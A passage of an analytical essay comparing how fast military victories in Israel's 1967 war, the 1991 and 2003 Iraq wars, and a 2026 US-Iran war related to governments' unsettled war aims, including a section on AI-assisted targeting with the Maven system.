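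Israel would return Sinai and the Golan if Egypt and Syria made peace and demilitarised the two territories. It would keep Gaza. The ministers could not agree on the West Bank and left it out.

The ministers understood the difficulty. In the minutes that Tablet published, the justice minister, Yaacov Shimshon Shapira, warned that the world would see a colony if Israel ruled the West Bank's Arabs without making them citizens, and that Jews would eventually become a minority if it did make them citizens. Allon observed that the land Jews felt attached to was full of Arabs, while the land taken from Egypt and Syria was mostly empty, and that the reverse would have been much easier.

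Egypt never received the offer. The historian Avi Raz traced it through the archives, and Bar-Joseph, reviewing his article, finds this part of his case convincing. Abba Eban, the foreign minister, described the terms to American officials as preliminary thoughts and did not ask them to pass anything on. The London Review of Books' review of *The Bride and the Dowry*, Raz's book on the war's aftermath, quotes Eban telling Eshkol that the offer was meant to help Washington resist a Soviet demand for unconditional withdrawal.

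The ministers had hurried because they expected American pressure, but it never came. Johnson said publicly on 19 June that an immediate return to the old lines would bring more fighting. On 14 August Dayan asked to build permanent bases and settlements on the Golan and the West Bank. Israel State Archives' *Security Cabinet meetings between July 27th and October 18th, 1967* records that some ministers wanted a policy before anyone created facts on the ground, and that the cabinet postponed the decision.

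About two weeks later Arab leaders met at Khartoum, in Sudan, and declared that there would be no peace with Israel, no recognition and no negotiations. Israelis generally took this as a refusal of everything. Raz puts more weight on the summit's call for political and diplomatic efforts to recover the land. The Arab governments' papers could help show which reading is right, but The Daily Beast notes that few are open. Bar-Joseph thinks Egypt was too humiliated to have accepted Israel's terms that summer anyway. On 30 October the cabinet cancelled the June resolution and demanded "secure borders" instead.

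### Resolution 242, another war and a treaty

On 22 November the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 242, which linked Israeli withdrawal to the right of every state in the region to live in peace. The English text calls for withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", while the French has "the territories". Israel relied on the English wording to argue that it could keep some of the territory. The resolution set no timetable, and the Arab governments wanted Israel to leave first and negotiate afterwards.

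In February 1973 Egypt, now under Anwar Sadat, gave the United States a proposal very similar to the Israeli cabinet's terms of June 1967. Egypt would end the state of war, accept Israel's existence, guarantee free passage for Israeli ships and demilitarise large parts of Sinai in return for getting its land back. In April the prime minister, Golda Meir, discussed the proposal with Dayan and Yisrael Galili, a senior minister. Galili said that it gave Israel everything it needed and was an alternative to war, but none of the three would accept a full withdrawal as the basis for talks. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Israel recovered and pushed both back, but more than 2,500 Israelis died.

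Bar-Joseph believes that returning to the 1967 principles could have prevented that war. He is probably right that Israel missed a chance, though nobody can know whether Sadat would have kept to the proposal once detailed talks began. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty on 26 March 1979, and Israel finished leaving Sinai in 1982. Begin, who signed the treaty as prime minister, had in June 1967 favoured trading all of Sinai for peace.

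### Security gained and a problem acquired

Karsh, Glickman and Inbar (2017), in *Rethinking the Six-Day War*, see the war as Israel's response to a real and general Arab threat. The treaty with Egypt supports a favourable judgement of the war, since it took Israel's strongest enemy out of the conflict and Israel obtained it by returning land captured in 1967. The immediate danger is less certain. American officials told Eban in May that they saw no sign of an imminent attack, and Begin said in 1982 that Egypt's troops in Sinai had not proved that Nasser meant to attack. But in June 1967 the ministers expected thousands of Israeli deaths.

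The case against the conquests rests mainly on the West Bank, where DW counted more than 400,000 settlers in 2017. Jordan made peace in 1994 without getting the West Bank back, and the Palestinians who live there still have no state. Israel pulled out of Gaza in 2005 and sent its army back in after Hamas's attack of October 2023.

Israel extended its law to the Golan in 1981, and the United States is the only major power to have recognised the move. Israel moved troops further into Syria in December 2024. In July 2026 Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, said that a security pact could lead to peace but that Syria would not give up its claim to the heights, according to Swan (2026, *Syrian security pact could pave way for peace deal with Israel*). The two governments held American-mediated talks in Jordan that August, according to Dalatey (2026, *Syria, Israel hold US-mediated talks to ease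 tensions, Syria news agency says*).

Speed mattered most on the Golan. If Dayan had waited another day to attack, a ceasefire would probably have left the heights in Syrian hands. In the West Bank, speed let the army take the territory before ministers had discussed it much, but they then had years of relative calm in which to choose a policy. Sinai was easier to give up because few people lived there and few Israelis regarded it as part of their homeland, but Israel returned it only after another war.

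| Front | Battlefield decision | War aims settled | Settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sinai | 5–6 June 1967 | 19 June 1967 (return it for peace); cancelled 30 October | Treaty with Egypt, 26 March 1979 |
| Gaza | 6 June 1967 | 19 June 1967 (keep it) | None |
| East Jerusalem | 7 June 1967 | 14 June 1967 (keep it) | None |
| West Bank | 7 June 1967 | Left open on 19 June 1967 | None over the territory; Jordan made peace in 1994 |
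| Golan Heights | 9–10 June 1967 | 19 June 1967 (return it for peace); cancelled 30 October | None; disengagement agreement in 1974 |

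## Iraq in 1991 and 2003: a ceasefire without terms and a capital without a government

The American-led coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 freed Kuwait, as its governments had publicly promised, whereas Israel's army in 1967 had captured far more than its ministers asked for. But the coalition stopped fighting before anyone had drafted terms for Iraq, and the United States spent the next twelve years policing the result. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove its ruler, Saddam Hussein, and took Baghdad in 21 days, before it had arranged for a government to replace his.

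### A hundred hours

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The UN Security Council authorised force to drive it out, and the United States spent more than five months assembling a coalition and moving troops to Saudi Arabia. On 15 January 1991, two days before the bombing began, President George H. W. Bush signed a written set of aims, which included forcing Iraq out of Kuwait and restoring Kuwait's rulers. He also told his forces to destroy the Republican Guard, Iraq's best-equipped troops and one of the main supports of Saddam Hussein's rule. Removing Saddam would become an aim only if Iraq did something outrageous, such as destroying Kuwait's oil fields. Iraqi troops did set the oil wells on fire, but Bush still did not make removing Saddam an aim. On 15 February he suggested in public that Iraqis might force Saddam out themselves.

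The ground attack began on 24 February. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, wanted the Marines and Arab troops to hold the Iraqis' attention in Kuwait while a large armoured force, VII Corps, swept through the desert to the west and cut off their retreat. The Marines advanced so quickly that he sent VII Corps forward about fifteen hours early. Pressed by the advance in Kuwait, Baghdad ordered its army out on the night of 25 February, and the columns started north before VII Corps could reach the roads to Basra.

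On the afternoon of 27 February, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Bush in the Oval Office that the job was nearly done, and Bush asked why they shouldn't end it that day. Powell telephoned Schwarzkopf, who had just told reporters that the Iraqis' way out was closed, and Schwarzkopf raised no objection. That evening The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour led with an American claim to be on the verge of total victory, although allied troops were still fighting a huge tank battle with the Republican Guard. It also carried four views on when and how the war should end. About two hours later, Bush announced that the attack would stop at midnight, Washington time, making the ground war exactly 100 hours long.

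Coalition forces did not close the Iraqi escape route. A CIA count from aerial photographs later found that about 840 Iraqi tanks had escaped, including at least 365 from the Republican Guard, nearly half of those it had brought to the war. By 3 March the American command was reporting 3,300 tanks and 2,200 artillery pieces destroyed or captured, according to *March 3, 1991*, an air force chronology. Those totals showed how badly the army as a whole had been damaged, but gave little indication of whether the divisions that kept Saddam in power had escaped.

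*Certain Victory*, the US Army's own account of the war by Scales and a team of officers, says in its introductory pages that the breadth and speed of the operation left many of those who fought in it unaware of the larger picture. Much the same was true of their commander, Schwarzkopf. In a television interview a month later, he said he had recommended continuing the advance. The White House pointed out that he had agreed to stop, and he apologised to Bush. Another day would probably have destroyed more of the Guard, though some of its units were already well to the north.

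### The tent at Safwan

Schwarzkopf chose the airfield at Safwan, just inside Iraq, for talks on 3 March because he mistakenly thought his troops had taken the area. He ordered VII Corps to take it immediately, and American units surrounded the Iraqis there and threatened them until they left, a day or two after the shooting was supposed to have stopped. The declassified transcript of the meeting, GulfLINK's *Cease Fire Discussions with Iraqis at Safwan Airfield* (1996), records a complaint from the leader of the Iraqi delegation, Lieutenant General Sultan Hashim Ahmad, that the place had been empty when the two sides agreed on it and was now full of American soldiers.

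The Iraqis arrived at the talks knowing even less about the battlefield. One Pentagon official told Kurdistan 24 that they were "arrogant and cocky". They were shocked to learn that the coalition held some 60,000 of their men, and when they saw the proposed ceasefire line, they asked why they should withdraw from land they occupied. In Slantchev's model of bargaining, the loser of a battle learns something about its chances. But Iraq had lost so quickly, with its communications in ruins, that the officers it sent to negotiate did not yet know how poor its chances were.

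Schwarzkopf wanted to avoid humiliating the Iraqis. The Roanoke Times (1991) reported that he told his guards to search them only once they were inside the tent, where photographers couldn't see. Washington sent no senior diplomat, and Schwarzkopf had drafted most of the agenda himself. It covered prisoners, minefields, Scud missiles and a line to keep the two armies apart. Ahmad opened by saying his delegation had all the authority it needed.

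Schwarzkopf told Ahmad that he had no authority "to pull my troops back 1 inch", although he could move them one kilometre back from an agreed line, according to the transcript on GulfLINK. He swore to God that the line would not become permanent. The two generals agreed to mark vehicles with peaceful intentions with orange flags, 100 by 80 centimetres, and Schwarzkopf joked that they could argue over inches and centimetres "if this was a negotiation".

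The coalition could have used the ceasefire meeting to negotiate. It held a large part of southern Iraq, which Saddam badly wanted back, and could have traded that land for concessions such as limits on how he treated his own people. Instead, according to the last page of the transcript on GulfLINK, Schwarzkopf promised near the end of the meeting to withdraw coalition forces from all of this territory as fast as possible once both sides had signed a ceasefire. Nobody had told him to use the land as leverage, because nobody in Washington had decided what to bargain for. Bush noticed that something was missing, and wrote in his diary that there had been "no battleship Missouri surrender", a reference to the ship on which Japan surrendered in 1945.

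### The helicopters

Ahmad's one request concerned helicopters, which he said officials sometimes needed for travel because Iraq's roads and bridges were down. In the exchange quoted in Mylroie's *Iraq's Real Coup* (1992), Schwarzkopf answered that this was "absolutely no problem" as long as the helicopters stayed away from his troops, and asked his staff to record that "military helicopters can fly over Iraq". Ahmad asked whether he meant armed ones too, and Schwarzkopf replied that his air force would not shoot at any helicopter over the parts of Iraq where the coalition had no forces.

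An uprising had started in Basra about two days earlier. It spread through the mostly Shia south and then to the Kurdish north, until the rebels held parts of 14 of Iraq's 18 provinces. Saddam's army put it down with tanks, artillery and helicopter gunships. Schwarzkopf later said that the Iraqis had "suckered" him by asking for transport flights, but the transcript shows that he had given them more than they asked for. John Major, the British prime minister, told Parliament in May that the coalition had agreed to the flights "without limitations of their use", according to Hansard (1991).

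Mylroie suspects that Schwarzkopf hoped the helicopter force would turn on Saddam, but she admits that she is speculating, and her evidence is mostly rumour from Iraqi exiles. A simpler explanation is that Schwarzkopf granted what looked like a small courtesy at the end of a friendly meeting, and nobody with him was responsible for asking why a defeated army wanted armed helicopters.

Haste can explain the mistake on 3 March, but the United States then had weeks to correct it. At a second meeting, on 17 March, it refused to let Iraq move its warplanes. It also warned Iraq that day about using helicopters to attack. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Military Warns Iraq to Keep Its Jets Grounded* reported an opposition claim that rebels were fighting 60 miles from Baghdad. Later that week, American fighters shot down two Iraqi jets that broke the ban, but on 26 March the White House announced that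 it would not shoot down helicopters. Mylroie says that within 48 hours thousands of Kurdish rebels were fleeing over the Turkish border. More than a million Kurds eventually fled towards Turkey and Iran.

Bush and his advisers feared joining a civil war and feared that Iraq would break up to Iran's advantage. They also hoped the Iraqi army would remove Saddam. On 29 March a senior official told the Washington Post that Bush expected Saddam to crush the rebels and the army to replace him afterwards. Nobody can say whether grounding the helicopters would have saved the uprising, since the rebels were badly organised and faced plenty of artillery. But by late March the administration had chosen to let Saddam win, and the speed of the campaign had very little to do with that choice.

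### Kuwait freed, Saddam still in power

The Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687 on 3 April, almost five weeks after the shooting stopped. Iraq had to accept its border with Kuwait, pay compensation and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and anything it might use to make a nuclear bomb. Sanctions would continue in the meantime. Iraq accepted three days later.

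Bush's defenders can fairly say that he did what the UN had asked. The Security Council had authorised a war to free Kuwait, and several Arab members of the coalition would have left if the Americans had marched on Baghdad. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that an invasion could have made the United States the occupying power in a bitterly hostile country. This could sound like an excuse when they published it in 1998, but events after 2003 made it look like good judgment. Kuwait's liberation, which the UN had authorised, also lasted. Iraq recognised Kuwait and its border in November 1994 and never invaded it again.

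There was no plan for Iraq itself. The United States, Britain and France barred Iraqi aircraft from the north in April 1991 and from the south in August 1992, and American and British pilots kept patrolling until 2003. UN inspectors destroyed many weapons, but Saddam obstructed them, and they left in 1998. In *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War* (2019), the army's official history, Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues begin their account in the tent at Safwan. They think "interwar" is a poor word for the next twelve years because a low-grade conflict persisted throughout.

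Iraq also had reason to doubt that the terms would be honored. Resolution 687 offered to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq had disarmed, but in May 1991 Robert Gates, Bush's deputy national security adviser, said that all possible sanctions would stay until Saddam was gone. That left Saddam with less reason to comply, and ordinary Iraqis suffered most from the sanctions.

Gideon Rose argues in *How Wars End* (2010) that governments regularly treat defeating the enemy as the main task of a war and leave the political arrangements for later. He says they should start with the political result they want and plan backwards. In 1991 Bush wanted Saddam gone but Iraq intact, orderly and strong enough to balance Iran, and he relied on unnamed Iraqi officers to achieve this.

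A slower ground war would have helped only slightly. It might have destroyed more of the Guard, and it would have given officials longer to draft terms. But they had already had five months of build-up and almost six weeks of bombing in which to draft them, and hardly anyone doubted during that time that the coalition would win. Clausewitz's warning about a war too quick for policy to influence therefore fits this war poorly.

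### Sixteen months and two months

President George W. Bush asked for a new plan to invade Iraq in November 2001, ten weeks after the 11 September attacks. According to Citizendium's *Iraq War, theater operational planning*, General Tommy Franks, who now held Schwarzkopf's old command, chose a headquarters to run the land forces that month, and planning picked up in April 2002 at V Corps, which would lead the army's advance. In a report on StrategyPage, the 3rd Infantry Division, which would do much of the fighting on the road to Baghdad, dates its part in the planning from early July 2002, which gave it more than eight months to prepare.

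The US government set up the Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance under Jay Garner, a retired general, on 20 January 2003, exactly two months before the invasion. Garner had to find a staff, hold a planning conference in February and move everyone to Kuwait in March. According to *The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA)* (Halchin 2007), the office was initially responsible for overseeing Iraq's reconstruction, but another organisation had replaced it by June.

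US officials had thought about the aftermath. War and Decision's *Selected documents on Post-War Planning for Iraq*, a list published by Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief at the time, includes papers on public order, rebuilding the Iraqi army and who would govern. The State Department had spent a year on a Future of Iraq project with Iraqi exiles. *After Saddam* (2008), by RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US military, describes the planning at Franks's headquarters, the land headquarters, the Pentagon, the State Department, the aid agency and the National Security Council. Another headquarters, Task Force IV, existed only for postwar planning and dissolved before it could run the occupation.

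Rival departments produced many studies on occupying Iraq in 2002 and 2003, but no single person or office was responsible for them. The departments mostly kept their studies to themselves, and the officers planning the land campaign didn't see them. In the Second World War, by contrast, the staff at General Eisenhower's headquarters who were writing the plan to occupy Germany received other departments' studies. Unlike the invasion of Iraq, the occupation had no commander who could settle disagreements over the plan and no date by which they had to be settled.

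The choice of a small force linked the two plans. Rayburn and colleagues say the government deliberately kept the invasion force small, partly because it thought new technology gave American troops a huge advantage and partly because it assumed that many Iraqis would welcome them. A Hoover Institution essay puts the force at one British, one Marine and two US Army divisions. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told the Senate in February 2003 that an occupation might need several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, called that estimate wildly off the mark.

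### Did speed explain the victory?

The invasion began on 20 March, and American troops took the centre of Baghdad on 9 April. Many people involved thought speed had been decisive. In RealClearHistory's *How We Took Saddam and His Airport by Surprise* (2025), an officer who crossed the Euphrates and advanced to Baghdad's airport writes that his unit pushed on after fighting for 50 hours with little rest. He says keeping up the momentum denied the Iraqis "time, space, and will to resist". Pentagon officials made the same case in 2003 and added that a fast advance had saved Iraq's bridges and oil wells from sabotage.

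Stephen Biddle, a political scientist then at the US Army War College, had already questioned this sort of explanation for 1991. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), he rejected the view that either technology alone or Iraqi weakness alone had made the Gulf War so one-sided. He argued that each magnified the other, because advanced weapons did terrible damage to soldiers who had not learned to dig in properly, post sentries or use cover.

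He then studied the question in Iraq. Within weeks of Baghdad's fall, he and colleagues were inspecting battlefields and interviewing people who had fought on either side, 176 interviews in all. He wanted to explain why the coalition had lost so few lives in the invasion and Iraq so little of its infrastructure, which is a narrower question than why the coalition won. For each claim about speed, he asked what should have happened on the ground if it were true.

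Many Iraqi soldiers, for instance, deserted long before the advance began, which suggests that its speed did not break the army's morale. One battalion of 520 men lost 90 to desertion before the bombing started, and had only 150 left when its commander surrendered. A mechanised brigade had shrunk by more than half before 21 March. In the one case where haste clearly affected Iraqi morale, it may have raised it. On 23 March an American supply company took a wrong turn into Nasiriyah, and Iraqis ambushed it. Biddle suggests that the pace of the advance contributed to this mistake, and that the mistake may have led the Iraqi troops defending the city, some of whom had been planning to desert, to fight.

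Speed doesn't explain why most of the bridges and oil fields survived in 2003 either. An engineer can blow up a properly wired bridge in seconds, so no army can drive fast enough to prevent it. Iraqi engineers had wired Kuwait's oil fields in about a month in 1991, but in 2003 they mostly didn't try. According to Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor's *Cobra II* (2006), Saddam feared another uprising like the one in 1991 more than he feared the Americans, and he wanted the bridges intact so that he could send troops south to crush it.

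The Iraqis had time to react to the advance. They shifted parts of four Republican Guard divisions into its path, and paramilitary fighters were waiting in the cities. But most of these forces fought very badly. At what the Americans called Objective Montgomery, west of Baghdad, a full-strength Iraqi battalion with 20 tanks in prepared positions met an American troop with seven tanks and six lighter armoured vehicles. The Iraqis fired at least 16 tank rounds, some from under a kilometre, and all missed. In Baghdad, paramilitaries charged tanks in the open, and American officers thought that one brigade had killed between 1,000 and 2,000 of them in two raids.

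Biddle concludes that Iraqi weakness may have been necessary for a victory with so few losses. Against defenders who could shoot accurately and hide, an equally fast advance might have led to heavy losses. When US Marines rehearsed this kind of fighting at an old air base in California, they took about 100 simulated casualties while defeating 160 defenders.

His evidence has limits. Captured officers talking to Americans in April 2003 had good reason to say they had never wanted to fight, although the rows of undamaged vehicles that advancing troops found without crews support their account. He doesn't claim, and can't show, that speed made no difference. He examines the invasion's toll and leaves the insurgency for other work. Hosmer (2007), in *Why the Iraqi resistance to the coalition invasion was so weak*, a study for the US Air Force, starts from the same observation, that the main puzzle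 was how the Iraqis behaved.

The cause of Iraq's defeat matters for judging fast wars because armies tend to learn from their victories. A small, fast force is a sound general model if speed beat Iraq, but it may fail against a more skilled enemy if Iraq lost because of bad marksmanship. The model was also a bad guide to the occupation, which had to deal with the Iraqis who had not deserted and with many who had gone home with their rifles.

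### Looting and two orders

When Saddam's government fell, its police and officials went home. Crowds looted the hospitals and the national museum and gutted 17 of Baghdad's 23 ministry buildings. American soldiers mostly watched; they had no orders to stop the looters and were too few to do it. Garner's office had sent the army a list of places to guard, with the central bank first and the museum second, but it had little effect. Garner reached Baghdad on 21 April, twelve days after the city fell.

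Meanwhile the army was preparing to go home. According to Gordon and Trainor, Franks flew to Baghdad on 16 April and told his commanders to expect the first units to leave within 60 days. He then replaced the headquarters that had run the invasion with a smaller one under a newly promoted three-star general. History News Network's *Occupation Plan for Iraq Faulted in Army History* reports that, according to another army history, the change surprised most senior commanders and went ahead over the objections of the army's vice chief of staff. Each decision made sense if the war was over. Bush declared the end of major combat on 1 May.

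L. Paul Bremer, a retired diplomat, arrived on 12 May to run the Coalition Provisional Authority, which replaced Garner's office. His first order, on 16 May, barred senior members of the Baath, Saddam's ruling party, from government jobs and removed party members from the top three levels of every ministry. Tens of thousands of people lost their posts, including many teachers, since promotion had often required joining the party. His second order, a week later, abolished the army and the defence ministry. In his memoir, quoted by 911plus, Bremer stresses that the order also provided for payments to former soldiers and for a new army. Payments to most of the soldiers began in July, after angry crowds of them protested in Baghdad.

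Graff (2023), in *Orders of Disorder*, asks who made the decisions to remove Baathists and dissolve the army, which is hard to establish. Feith briefed Bush and his advisers on removing Baathists on 10 March and showed Bremer a draft order on 9 May. But around the same time in March, Bush also approved a plan to keep much of the regular army and use it for reconstruction. Several of his senior advisers later said the order dissolving the army had surprised them. The US government had months to decide what to do with the army, then reversed its decision in about two weeks without a proper debate.

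Bremer's defenders say, with good reason, that the army had already dissolved itself. The conscripts had gone home and looters had stripped the barracks. Many Shia and Kurds would also have hated to see Saddam's officers back in command. But the army could still have been recalled and paid, and some American officers were already talking to Iraqi commanders about doing so. After 23 May, those commanders had lost their pensions as well as their jobs, or at least thought they had.

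Rayburn and colleagues say that the two orders made the situation "far worse". In their account, Sunni resistance groups, Islamist terrorists, Shia militias, Iran and Kurdish factions moved into the space the state had left by the summer of 2003. American leaders still reduced their forces further and tried to hand the problem to the UN or NATO, until bombings and the growing insurgency made that impossible. Uprisings broke out across the country in April 2004. The authority handed power to an Iraqi government on 28 June 2004, but the fighting grew into a civil war between Sunnis and Shia. By the army's own account, senior commanders did not recognise the civil war until 2006 because they still believed that most of the violence was a reaction to foreign troops.

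By then, American inspectors had also searched Iraq for more than a year and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Eliminating such weapons had been one of the war's main aims.

### Would a slower advance have helped?

George W. Bush himself made one version of the case against speed in August 2004, when he told *Time* that the United States had suffered from "catastrophic success". He said it had won so fast that enemies who should have surrendered or died had escaped to fight again. The advance did bypass towns full of paramilitaries, but a slower one might not have caught them, since they wore civilian clothes and could go home whenever they liked.

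Basra offers a rough test of a slower approach. British troops reached the edge of the city in the first days of the war, then waited outside for about two weeks, making raids and hoping that the residents would rise against the Baath. The residents didn't, perhaps because they remembered what had happened to them in 1991. The British drove in on 6 April, and looting broke out as it did in Baghdad. Waiting outside could not provide a local government or enough soldiers to police a large city.

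Delaying the invasion would have helped if the US government had used the time to prepare. The 4th Infantry Division was still at sea when the war began, because Turkey had refused to let it invade from the north. Waiting a month would have allowed it to reach Kuwait, ready to follow the first wave, and given Garner time to build a staff. But the government had already had well over a year, and had used it to make the invasion force smaller. In April it cancelled the deployment of another division that was due to join the occupation. The government's confidence in speed did more damage than the speed itself, because officials who believed that a fast force could do the work of a large one had little reason to ask what the large one might be needed for afterwards.

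Better planning would certainly have reduced the looting and might have saved the Iraqi army, but it is less clear that it could have produced a stable Iraq. Hendrickson and Robert Tucker, in a study for the Army War College, doubted that outsiders can acquire the skill to rebuild what its foreword calls "decapitated states". Iraq's Sunni Arabs would have lost their dominant position under almost any elected government, and some would probably have fought to keep it. If that is right, the mistake was the earlier decision to pursue an aim that no army could achieve, rather than the timetable or the plan.

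### The same army, twelve years apart

When the coalition stopped fighting in 1991, Iraq still had a government that could sign an agreement, as Austria had when Prussia stopped in 1866, but the coalition had no terms ready. Saddam then signed whatever the UN wrote and cheated on it. In 2003 the United States set out to remove the government and left nobody to sign, much as the Prussians had done by accident at Sedan. The younger Bush's advisers, several of whom had worked for his father, wanted to avoid another ending like the Safwan ceasefire. This time they removed Saddam, but they again left the politics of Iraq until after the battle, which was how he had stayed in power in 1991.

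The first war also made the second harder. Many Shia in the south no longer trusted American encouragement. Saddam feared another Shia uprising, and Gordon and Trainor describe how he built up the paramilitary Fedayeen and stored weapons in southern towns to stop one. In March 2003 those fighters attacked American supply lines instead. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded V Corps, told reporters that the enemy was a bit different from the one his forces had war-gamed against.

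| War | Battlefield decision | War aims settled | Settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 26–28 February 1991 | Freeing Kuwait: by 15 January 1991. Terms for Iraq: 3 April 1991 | Iraq accepted the UN's terms on 6 April 1991 and recognised Kuwait's border in November 1994; none on the rest before 2003 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 April 2003 (fall of Baghdad) | Removing Saddam: by 17 March 2003, when Bush told him to leave. Timetable for Iraqi self-rule: 15 November 2003 | None with the old government; handover to an Iraqi government on 28 June 2004, during an insurgency |

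## The war against Iran since February 2026: AI-assisted targeting and shifting aims

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, called this nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). President Donald Trump expected the war to take four or five weeks. The main bombing campaign ended after 38 days, only a few days later than he had expected, but in early December the United States and Iran were still exchanging fire and had no peace agreement.

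### The twelve days of June 2025

The February 2026 war was the second against Iran in less than nine months. On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. A ceasefire followed on 24 June without a settlement, and the United States and Iran never agreed on what Iran could keep or rebuild. Iran refused to let international inspectors into the bombed sites, so outsiders could not check what had happened to its enriched uranium. By February 2026 Trump was telling Congress that Iran had restarted the programme. Both wars began while the United States and Iran were negotiating, which made later offers harder to believe.

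### What the software sped up

American officers did much of their targeting in 2026 with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven is a *decision-support system*, meaning software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets or options for people to approve. It combines intelligence from different sources, flags likely targets and ranks them. This speeds up the *kill chain*, the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike. Someone spots a possible target in satellite images, drone video or intercepted signals, then locates and tracks it. Someone else chooses a weapon, an officer approves the strike, and analysts check what it hit. The language model Claude worked inside Maven as an extra layer of reasoning, although the Pentagon had just labelled Claude's maker, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk in a dispute over terms of use.

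In a demonstration described by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

It is harder to say how much of the opening assault depended on the software. Many accounts repeat a figure of about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* (2026) takes it from an unnamed analysis that counted sorties, or flights by single aircraft, and one sortie can hit several targets or none. The figure of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is firmer because General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave it himself. But he also called the attack the result of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*, so American staffs had prepared much of the first day's target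 list slowly.

The strike with the largest political effect also came from patient intelligence work. It killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and senior commanders meeting at his Tehran compound. Israeli spies had hacked nearby street cameras to study the area, according to a Financial Times report cited in Forces News' *One thousand five hundred strikes in 24 hours*.

Maven probably mattered more once the prepared list of targets began to run out. LatestLY reported that Caine said on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets had emerged during the fighting. That is about 105 a day, on top of the planned strikes. A missile launcher that leaves its shelter may be gone in an hour, so a staff that needs a day to process the sighting will miss it.

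### The case for a faster kill chain

Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had made speed official policy seven weeks before the war. In an AI strategy issued on 9 January, he told commanders that military AI was a race and that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He directed them to treat cycle time, the time a process takes from start to finish, as a decisive variable. He wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". He wanted new commercial AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release. One of his projects, Agent Network, was to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

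Hegseth's strategy requires monthly reports on how quickly the department deploys AI and how fast its operations run, but it has no measure of whether faster operations help a government achieve its aims in a war. A plan for adopting software does not have to include that assessment, but someone else in the government then has to make it.

Cooper made the military case for AI in a video on 11 March. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports him saying that AI tools could turn hours or days of work into seconds, so that American leaders could decide "faster than the enemy can react". He also said that people would always make the final decision to shoot. His argument for speed applies John Boyd's old argument about dogfights to a whole theatre of war.

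Good evidence suggests that speed helped at the tactical level. By 10 March Iran was launching 90% fewer ballistic missiles and 83% fewer drones than at the start, according to Caine. Iran may have been saving some of its missiles, so the fall in launches does not measure exactly what the strikes destroyed. Speed also helped outside bombing. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites the head of Air Force special operations as saying that AI had cut the time needed to get a warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Thirteen American service members had died by the April ceasefire, a small number for a campaign of this size.

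Israel's war in Gaza had already shown that a larger supply of targets does not necessarily shorten a war. After Hamas's attack in October 2023, the Israeli army used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings to bomb and another, Lavender, to flag suspected fighters. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The army replied that its analysts checked targets independently. The defence analyst John Arquilla blames many of the civilian deaths on officers habitually deferring to the software. But commanders also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill, and those rules would have killed many people at any speed. The war lasted two years, and Hamas was still armed when a ceasefire began in October 2025.

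### A month of changing aims

In the video announcing the attack on Iran, Trump told Iranians to take over their government. He also promised to destroy Iran's missiles and navy and to deny it a nuclear weapon, according to a Reuters timeline in Malay Mail (2026). On 2 March he listed four objectives: the missiles, the navy, the nuclear programme and Iran's support for armed groups abroad. His notification to Congress started the legal time limit on wars it has not authorised, but he gave no timetable. On 6 March he wrote that there would be no deal "except UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER".

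A week later he was less ambitious, calling an uprising "a big hurdle" for people without weapons. Michigan Public (2026) noted that by the war's fourth week he had stopped calling for one. Asked when the war would end, he said it would end when he felt it in his bones.

The administration denied that its aims had changed. At the beginning of April the White House's *President Trump's Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026) collected more than thirty statements by officials to prove it. Missiles, the navy and nuclear weapons recur throughout, but other aims appear in some statements and not in others. On 30 March Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, began his list with Iran's air force, which Trump's list of 2 March had left out, and did not mention the armed groups. The collection omits the calls for an uprising and for unconditional surrender.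 Only one statement names the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and which Iran had been blocking since the first days of the war.

The White House was partly right, because the list of things it wanted the military to destroy stayed fairly constant. But that list left out its war aims, which shifted from removing the Iranian government to securing its surrender and then to making a deal with it.

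The killing of Khamenei made that last aim harder to achieve, because it removed Iran's highest authority before the United States had proposed any terms. Iran did keep a working government, unlike France in 1870. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him within weeks, and the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was soon negotiating. But in July Mojtaba was still vowing to avenge his father.

Meanwhile the air campaign's results made the war look nearly over. On 9 March Trump called it "very complete, pretty much". Two days later he told Axios (2026) that there was "practically nothing left" to hit and that the military was well ahead of schedule. By then the military had struck about 5,500 targets. It kept bombing for almost four more weeks and struck about 7,500 more.

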